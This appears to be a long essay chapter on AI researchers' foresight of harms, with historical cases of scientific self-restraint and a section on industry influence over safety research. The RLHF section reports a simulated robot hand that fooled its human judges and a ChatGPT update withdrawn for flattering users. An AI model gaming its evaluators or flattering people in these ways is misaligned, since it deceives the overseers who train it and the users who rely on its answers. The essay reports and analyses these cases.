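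Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, evaluated its first year with a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers who responded to their survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The issues the panel raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use and unrepresentative data.

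The survey was small, so the true share whose projects changed could be from 37% to 77%. Researchers also have a reason to speak well of a panel whose approval they need for funding. Even so, 58% is so far above the 2.2% of NeurIPS papers that the timing probably explains some of the difference. The evaluation measured changes to research plans, but nobody checked whether the panel had foreseen the right harms.

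Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) also recommended earlier reviews. The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups. It made six recommendations:

- individual researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power it used
- they should make it normal to discuss those consequences
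- research leaders should review them earlier
- leaders should praise researchers who identify harms
- conferences and journals should consider how well authors have engaged with the consequences when they judge papers
- they should set up a separate review based on risk

The Partnership also held that the greater a paper's contribution, the more its authors should consider its impact. This divides the effort sensibly, since a few of the 1,898 papers from 2020 have mattered far more than the rest. But it works less well when researchers don't know their work is important. The makers of GPT-3 knew, but the inventors of attention did not.

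People improve at forecasting mainly by finding out when they were wrong. An author who warns of surveillance in 2020 and moves on to another project never learns whether the warning was correct. Partnership on AI was therefore too hopeful when it compared anticipating harm to a muscle that gets stronger with exercise. It did accept that many researchers would feel unprepared, and it listed a false sense of security among the risks of its recommendations.

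### What researchers think they can know

At a German centre for basic research on intelligence, a philosopher and two sociologists interviewed 21 of their colleagues about responsibility. The professors, postdocs and doctoral students spoke in seven groups, for about 90 minutes each. When asked about a project's best possible outcome, they tended to describe a better model or a more efficient experiment. One doctoral student thought the work might be fruitful in 10 to 50 years.

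Many of the 21 said it was too early to know the consequences while a project was under way, and that after publication the consequences were out of their control. David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology, described a similar dilemma in 1980. He argued that people cannot foresee a technology's harms when it is new and easy to change, and that by the time they can, it has become hard to change.

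But the German researchers overlooked the period between finishing a paper and publishing it, when its authors know what they have found and can still decide who gets it.

Some researchers could foresee distant harms from their work when they tried. A professor who worked on recognising faces and emotions described how small advances like his group's could end up in street cameras, linked to personal databases and controlled by a government, perhaps even a German one. A colleague replied that it would be worse to leave such research to private companies.

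The interviews covered a single institute, where the interviewers also worked, and students may have been careful about what they said in front of their supervisors. But Kimberly Do and colleagues at the University of Washington heard something similar when they interviewed 20 computer scientists from several fields for a study published in 2023. The interviewees thought it was important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no procedure for it, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. Lack of time and incentive may therefore limit researchers' foresight as much as the difficulty of predicting harms does.

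Surveys suggest that researchers worry more about AI in general than about their own papers. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It found that 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Only 6% of the 2020 statements had discussed effects on the media. Part of this gap exists because ChatGPT came out in the meantime and most papers have little to do with the media. Even so, few authors seem to think their own research will contribute to AI misinformation, although some research must.

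The respondents' dates were much less reliable than their list of worries. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey only a year earlier, the date had been 2060. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the date was 2116. Since a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, much of this 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions. Bengio, too, moved his estimate by decades within a few months. Relying on such a date to postpone safety work is therefore very risky.

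### GPT-2 and the harms that came later

OpenAI put much more effort into foresight in 2019 than most NeurIPS authors did a year later. When it announced GPT-2 that February, it listed malicious uses, from fake news to phishing, and released only the smallest version of the model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, to give people time to study the risks and prepare.

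Others soon had the technology despite the delay. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

In October a Harvard student, Max Weiss, showed that one of the predicted harms was already feasible. He used a version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them to a government website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

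Yet OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, and no wave of misuse followed once anyone could download the full model. This counts against the idea that withholding GPT-2 had prevented the harm. People who wanted to deceive others at scale apparently still found it cheaper to write the text themselves or hire somebody to do it.

The harms on OpenAI's list arrived, mostly years later and with better models. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, trained an open model on the notoriously abusive forum 4chan and let it publish about 15,000 posts there in a day. In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 sites that seemed to consist largely of text written by AI. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from using its models, though the models did not seem to have brought any of them many more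 readers.

OpenAI was therefore right about the kinds of harm, and it never committed to a date. A nine-month delay was no use against harms that were three to five years away and would come from other models. Critics who mocked the company for exaggerating the danger made the opposite mistake if they concluded that it was imaginary because they saw little harm in 2019.

The list of malicious uses also left out harm done by people who didn't intend it. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after one of them submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI had warned in a note published with GPT-2 that such models do not distinguish fact from fiction, but it had not foreseen that millions of people would soon treat one as a reliable source of facts.

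### A safety method that helped to sell chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known case of safety research with a large commercial effect. Paul Christiano developed it with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, and they published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to teach machines goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

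In the form that OpenAI later used for chatbots, people compare two answers, $A$ and $B$, and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose $A$ about 73% of the time. Engineers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. In 2017, researchers used the method to train a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour to make.

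The team noticed straight away that the method rewards whatever people approve of, even when they have been fooled. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. The same kind of failure occurred eight years later in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which the company put down partly to a new training signal based on users' approval.

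They were less prepared for the method's commercial success. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company used the method again for ChatGPT that November, and investors and rival companies rushed into the field. Leike later said the public's response had surprised OpenAI.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a January 2023 essay, "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He had wanted to get a simple method working so that researchers could move on to the harder problem of training AI whose actions people cannot judge. He thought RLHF had sped up AI only a little, since engineers could get nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers. Somebody would also have developed it anyway, he thought, as it became more useful. He argued that holding it back would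 have led people to underestimate their models until a more sudden jump later. But he warned against equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, objected that Christiano had left out the most important effect. He thought RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a viable product, and that ChatGPT had brought in billions of dollars and set off a race. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained by imitation would have caused much the same excitement, because people were impressed that they could talk to a capable model at all.

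OpenAI's comparisons partly support both men. People preferred models trained by imitation to the original GPT-3, and preferred models trained with RLHF to both. Imitation would therefore have produced a worse chatbot, but perhaps one good enough to start the boom. Nobody can say how much later the boom would have come without RLHF, and Christiano's estimate is a judgement on his own work. He also argues that someone else would have invented the method, which is the argument Hinton called "the normal excuse". It is more convincing in Christiano's case because the method was useful to every company with a language model.

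In both this case and the diffusion case, the researchers were better at foreseeing what their method could do than how other people would use it. This is unsurprising, because they had seen the robot hand in their own experiments but had learned nothing there about investors or pornographers. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that researchers who want to foresee more should ask people who know the likely users.

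### How to test researchers' foresight

Most of this evidence consists of vague predictions that people compared with events afterwards, if at all. In a better test, authors would state before publication how likely a specific harm is by a specific date. GPT-3's developers, for instance, could have given the probability that a court would penalise a lawyer by the end of 2023 for citing cases invented by a language model. Evaluators could then grade each forecast with the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A court did penalise lawyers for this in 2023, so an author who said 10% would have scored 0.81 and one who said 60% would have scored 0.16.

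One forecast proves little, so the test would need hundreds from many papers. Outside experts and people who have read only the papers' abstracts should answer the same questions. If the authors did best, that would support the claim that builders are especially well placed to foresee harm. If the outside experts did better, a careful researcher would have to consult them. If nobody could predict when harm would occur, researchers should favour precautions that don't depend on timing, such as watching for misuse and keeping the ability to withdraw a model.

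A warning may turn out false because people heeded it and took precautions. Some forecasting questions should therefore concern events that the authors' precautions hardly affect, such as how soon another group will reproduce the work. Scoring is also no use for predictions of the worst harms, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. A good record of predictions about lawyers and spam is only weak evidence of good judgement about losing control of AI.

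A rough version of the test could start now, because Ashurst and colleagues put all the 2020 statements online and six years have passed. Judges could take the papers that turned out to matter most and check which of the predicted harms happened and which harms came without warning. They could say little about dates, because so few statements include any.

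## What happened when physicists and biologists restrained their own research

In 1933, five years before the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction that could release the energy inside atoms. He soon warned the British government that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, but he could not hold back nuclear physics on his own.

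Physicists and biologists have tried several times to collectively restrain their own research. The useful questions about each attempt are who raised the alarm, who set the limits, what the limits left out, and whether they held and why.

### Szilard and Fermi

By 1935, Szilard had a plan for nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought a chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy, and when he patented his ideas to keep some control over them, they suspected he wanted money.

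Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. If a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction was possible after all. Szilard wanted to keep any such finding from the Germans, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote when it is your chance of dying of pneumonia.

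Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing the danger down and Szilard by preparing for it. They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about secrecy. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger is real, $q$ the chance that secrecy would then prevent the harm, $L$ the size of the harm and $C$ the cost of secrecy. Secrecy is worth trying if

$$p\,q\,L > C.$$

If $p = 0.1$ and secrecy has a one-in-ten chance of working ($q = 0.1$), the harm must be more than 100 times as bad as the secrecy for secrecy to be justified. An atomic bomb in Hitler's hands would easily have met that condition. Fermi's better objections concerned $C$ and $q$. He regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, so $C$ was high for him, and he thought physicists everywhere were already working on fission, which would put $q$ close to zero.

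### How France defeated the plan

By mid-March 1939, Szilard's and Fermi's groups at Columbia had both found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, both Hungarian refugees, argued for secrecy, and Fermi agreed to abide by the majority. He had someone ask the journal to delay publication.

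Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, however, had just published the same finding. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later, Fermi sent Joliot a letter that described his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. Szilard's cable did not come for weeks, and the French concluded that he had dropped the idea.

On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a detailed proposal. Physicists would submit papers as usual, and the journals would certify who had made a discovery first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

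Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and he soon decided to publish. The French had seen a news release that wrongly suggested the Americans had already revealed the discovery. They also expected no bomb for many years, believed in open science, and feared losing both credit and money for research on nuclear power if others published first. As far as they knew, the proposal came only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

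On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The plan had failed after one refusal because Columbia saw no point in staying silent alone.

### The secret that physicists kept

The physicists' second attempt at secrecy worked. In April 1940, an American government committee on uranium refused to act on secrecy, and an admiral suggested that physicists censor themselves. Szilard was already withholding a paper on how to build a reactor. He had also proposed paying young physicists extra for not publishing, because they had no established reputations to rely on.

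Fermi's measurements showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but George Pegram, the head of his department, persuaded him to do so. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

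Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the element we now call plutonium. Two physicists at Berkeley then published the first step towards making it, because they had not seen its connection with fission. After protests, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and promised their authors eventual publication with the original date. Within weeks, physicists had stopped all sensitive publication on fission in the United States without help from the government.

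France was collapsing, and that made the danger much easier to believe in. Breit's plan also protected authors' credit, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. But the physicists were keeping results from the Germans while they went on trying to build the bomb. Szilard had helped get Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt in 1939. The secrecy of 1940 is therefore weak evidence about whether scientists can agree not to develop something.

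### Objections from inside the bomb project

By 1945 some of the scientists wanted to limit how the government used the bomb. On 11 June a seven-member committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, which included Szilard, sent Washington a secret report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The committee argued that scientists had once been able to "disclaim direct responsibility" for the uses of their discoveries but could no longer do so because nuclear power was too dangerous. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The members feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control.

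They expected that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The forecast was unusually good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but it did not change the decision to use the bomb. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi advised the government that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four gave this firm advice while disclaiming any special competence in political and military problems. According to OSTI, the US energy department's information office, the government's Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June that the bomb should be used without warning.

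The army also limited what the public could learn about the objection. Wellerstein (2012) shows in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that censors cut several purely political passages before the report appeared in print in 1946. One of the deleted sentences was a warning that an unannounced attack might make other nations see America as a new Germany.

Joseph Rotblat had already left the Manhattan Project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to go home. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point.

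When Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

An intelligence officer confronted Rotblat's superior with a file accusing Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily disproved the accusation, but he had to promise not to tell anyone why he was really leaving. He had to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not set an example. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could explain publicly why he left Anthropic.

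### What Pugwash could do

After the war Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped to start the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, beginning in 1957. Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had called for such meetings in a 1955 manifesto. According to the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a Canadian businessman paid for the first one, in his home town of Pugwash, and members later played a key behind-the-scenes role in drafting nuclear treaties. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

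The Nobel organisation is hardly a neutral judge of its own laureates. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more cautious in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have influenced governments directly, but its informal work is hard to assess and many documents are still secret. Some critics have seen the Western scientists as unwitting tools of Soviet policy.

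The best-known claim is about the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. In a discussion of the case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, its author says that the talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators keener on extensive limits, but that the treaty did not depend on the talks. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. His first example is the partial test ban of 1963, which followed years of public alarm about fallout.

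Pugwash gave governments ideas for limiting weapons they already had, and never asked physicists to stop research. Governments, unlike a group of scientists, could enforce those weapons limits on each other.

### The moratorium on splicing genes

Biologists went further in 1974 and stopped some of their own experiments. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 other laboratories could make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

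Berg led the group that replied, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Most were biologists, but the organisers also invited lawyers and journalists. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that became stricter with the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded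 most of the American research, turned these ideas into rules for the institutions it supported. It relaxed them within a few years as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

The limits held because they were temporary and narrow, and because NIH could withhold funding. Biologists also gave up little by waiting a few months, because hardly any companies had a stake in the technique yet.

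### Did the biologists ask the right question?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and the historian Benjamin Hurlbut think people have drawn the wrong lesson from Asilomar. In "CRISPR Democracy", a 2015 article with Krishanu Saha, they argue that the scientists reduced a large public question to a technical one about organisms escaping from laboratories. The agenda left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. It also did little to prepare anyone for later disputes over genetically modified crops, which companies released on purpose. Hurlbut has argued separately that the story of Asilomar leads people to expect scientists to identify the problems while the law tries to catch up.

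Berg answered such criticism by saying the omissions were deliberate. He argued that the participants had only a few days, that safety was the urgent problem, and that gene therapy was still speculative. He also thought that meeting in front of journalists had earned the public's trust.

Berg's defence works for the moratorium. Biologists had stopped work because of a specific hazard and needed to know how to resume safely, which they might never have worked out at a meeting about the whole future of genetics. Official bodies did take up human gene therapy in the 1980s. But leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because in the same decade as the moratorium the Soviet Union began a huge secret programme that used the new genetics to make more dangerous germs. Rules for careful laboratories could not have stopped the programme, but if the meeting had discussed weapons, more people might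 have been looking for it.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also support the critics. When Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976, the city council imposed its own moratorium and appointed a board of residents with no special expertise. After months of study, the board let the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The public could handle the question, and consulting them did not stop Cambridge from becoming one of the world's biggest centres of biotechnology.

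The argument resumed in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers put biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms on the programme. That answered the complaint that the agenda was too narrow, but not the more basic complaint about who chooses it, since the organisers did so again.

### Two pauses over bird flu

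By 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. An American government advisory board worried that someone might use the results to cause a pandemic and asked the journals to leave out the details.

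In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits and let governments review the rules. The advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers were out by the end of that summer. Everyone seems to have kept to the pause, which was fairly easy because the main experiments were already finished.

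The government imposed the second pause. In the summer of 2014, workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and officials found forgotten vials of smallpox at another. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists called for limits on research that makes dangerous viruses spread more easily, while another group defended it. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

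The US government's funding pause lasted because the people who wanted to do the experiments did not control the money, but the pause could not bind foreign or privately funded laboratories. In December 2017 the government replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals, which covered only a handful of projects in its first five years. In May 2025, after thirteen years of argument without a settled rule, President Trump ordered another pause while officials rewrote the policy.

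### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the mirror versions. A bacterium built from them might escape immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. Most of the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria could not attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale.

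Several of them had a professional interest in building such cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project when she understood the risk. She and her colleagues thought making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They wanted work on single mirror molecules to continue, because these might make long-lasting drugs.

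The scientists who opposed creating mirror bacteria took Szilard's side of his argument with Fermi, but at an earlier stage of the research and with far better-known colleagues. They also asked researchers to give up a goal that offered few benefits and no profits. Deciding where to stop on the way to a mirror cell is harder. When scientists met in Manchester in September 2025, they disagreed about mirror versions of the ribosome, the machine with which a cell makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for producing drugs, but it would also solve one of the hardest problems in building a mirror bacterium.

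No law yet specifically forbids that last step. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which a member of the Franck committee had co-founded, noted that the world still had no plan to deal with the risk. The restraint seems to have held so far, but nobody has been close enough to succeeding to be tempted to continue.

### How AI compares

| Attempt | Who raised the alarm | Who set the limits | What the limits left out | Did they hold? |
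|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard | Physicists | Research itself | No |
| Fission, 1940 | Szilard and Breit | Physicists and editors | Building the bomb | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Biologists | Biologists, then NIH | Weapons, human genetics | Yes |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Government advisers | Flu researchers | Finished experiments | Yes |
| Virus funding, 2014–17 | Outside scientists, after accidents | White House | Foreign and private work | Yes |
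| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Scientists, some in the field | No binding limits yet | Mirror molecules | Untested |

The table overstates the success of self-restraint, because most of the limits were temporary or required little sacrifice from the researchers. Only the mirror-life scientists asked their field to give up a goal permanently.

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and Szilard had to persuade only a few laboratories, so the number of actors may not be the main obstacle in AI. But like Joliot, each company can find a proposal to slow down very reasonable and still refuse because it expects the others to continue. The employees who called in July 2026 for tools to pace AI development recognised this problem when they asked for international cooperation. Szilard's experience suggests that the first approach should come from people the rivals already trust.

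The cost of entry is harder to judge. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, which makes restraint easier. But copying one soon becomes cheap, as the two graduates who reproduced GPT-2 showed, and open models are only months behind the best. A limit on the leading companies would therefore cause a shorter delay than a limit on mirror bacteria, because nobody has a working mirror cell to copy.

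Commercial stakes are the biggest difference. The biologists at Asilomar mostly worked at universities and depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. No public agency has that power over companies that fund their own AI research. Berg foresaw this problem in his own field. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists at public institutions to agree on regulation with the public as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles came out of a meeting at the same conference centre, but had no comparable funding power behind them.

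AI work is also harder to see. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing, but AI companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons, and they can build just as fast in private. Restraint in AI therefore needs more disclosure. Franck and colleagues said that no paper agreement would be enough, and wanted inspectors to ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it. Advanced chips and large data centres may be the nearest equivalent in AI, since they are expensive and hard to hide. But an inspector could count the chips in a building without knowing whether the company was using them to answer customers' questions or to train its next model, so she would also need access to the company's records.

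The example of mirror life suggests a narrower limit on AI. Critics of mirror life can continue nearly all of their chemistry if they give up making mirror bacteria. Dario Amodei has proposed a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, which would similarly leave most uses of AI alone. But companies have strong reasons to want those systems, whereas almost nobody needs a mirror bacterium.

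## Do employers' interests bend the safety agenda?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz examines the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Five weeks later, Amodei called for a legal limit on the speed of the same process. The two positions are compatible, because a company may be happy to slow down if its rivals must too. But they help explain why many people don't want builders to decide what counts as safe enough.

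### What a funding tie can show

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared how technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies once did. They looked up the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies, and the share was similar among those who worked on AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this money helps companies look responsible, influence what scientists plan to study and find receptive academics.

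If a company picks academics who already agree with it, its money hasn't changed their minds, though it may make them more prominent. Research on tobacco came closer to measuring an effect. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero sorted 106 review articles on passive smoking by their authors' ties to the industry. Authors with ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless in 94% of their reviews, compared with 13% for other authors. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare conclusions in this way, so they show how many academics are exposed to pressure but not how many give in to it.

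Companies also do much of the research themselves. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new American AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. These figures suggest that fewer people outside the companies can check their results, though they don't show that any of those results are wrong.

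*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looks more directly at what companies study. It counted generative AI papers from five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' 1,527 papers averaged 78 citations each, far more than the universities'. Across both groups, 1,178 papers concerned safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias and other problems that appear once people use a product. There was little research on medicine, finance, addictive features or copyright.

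Some of these gaps are convenient for the companies. A company facing lawsuits from authors has little reason to publish a study of how much copyrighted text its model can reproduce. But the pattern also has innocent explanations. People who train models naturally study training, and they may reasonably leave research on AI in hospitals to doctors. The count also leaves out any research the companies didn't publish.

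*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains how a company can mislead people by choosing which genuine results to publish. Suppose a product is harmful and a good study would detect the harm 80% of the time. If the company runs five such studies, the chance that at least one misses it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, and the company can publish only that one. It can also publicise partial remedies, as tobacco companies did with cigarette filters. A sound paper on making a chatbot less flattering could also mislead readers if they took it as evidence that the company had its products under control.

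Apart from the dispute over Gebru's paper at Google, there is some testimony that AI companies hold back inconvenient work. In April 2025 an employee told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had stopped research showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The employee said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because the paper might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. That December, *Wired* reported that an economist had left OpenAI complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of that research.

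Mowshowitz says the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain findings that are embarrassing for the companies, alarming, or both. Researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted that industry research was neutral, but companies have excellent scientists and data on how huge numbers of people use their products. The evidence justifies suspicion about what is missing from the companies' research, but not dismissing what they do publish.

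### Safety staff and the launch date

A company can publish honest research and still ignore it when a product is due. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen technology workers responsible for AI ethics for a study published in 2023. The workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, where managers were rewarded for improving metrics and ethical problems were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade people, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

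Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for a study published in 2021. They found that many companies acted on ethical problems only under pressure from customers, journalists or other outsiders. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. They found that engineers who depended on their employer for a visa or could not afford to lose their job felt less able to object.

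Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven when the company abolished it in March 2023. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had told the team that the pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers was "very, very high". Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI, but it lost people whose job was to help designers apply those rules.

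OpenAI has described a similar failure of its own. Before it released the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

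Safety staff therefore seem to gain influence when they can stop a launch without persuading the manager who wants it, and when people outside the company are watching. These studies are small, and the people who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated. Most interviewees worked on ordinary products, and a team that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities today probably has more authority, because its company has publicly promised to run the tests.

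### Two promises that did not last

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That month *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people, reported that the team had never received anything close to this amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

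The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power while the company kept buying more. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026. OpenAI kept doing safety research after it closed the team, but it broke a numerical promise less than a year after making it, and the public learned of this only because employees talked about it.

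Anthropic went further in 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead.

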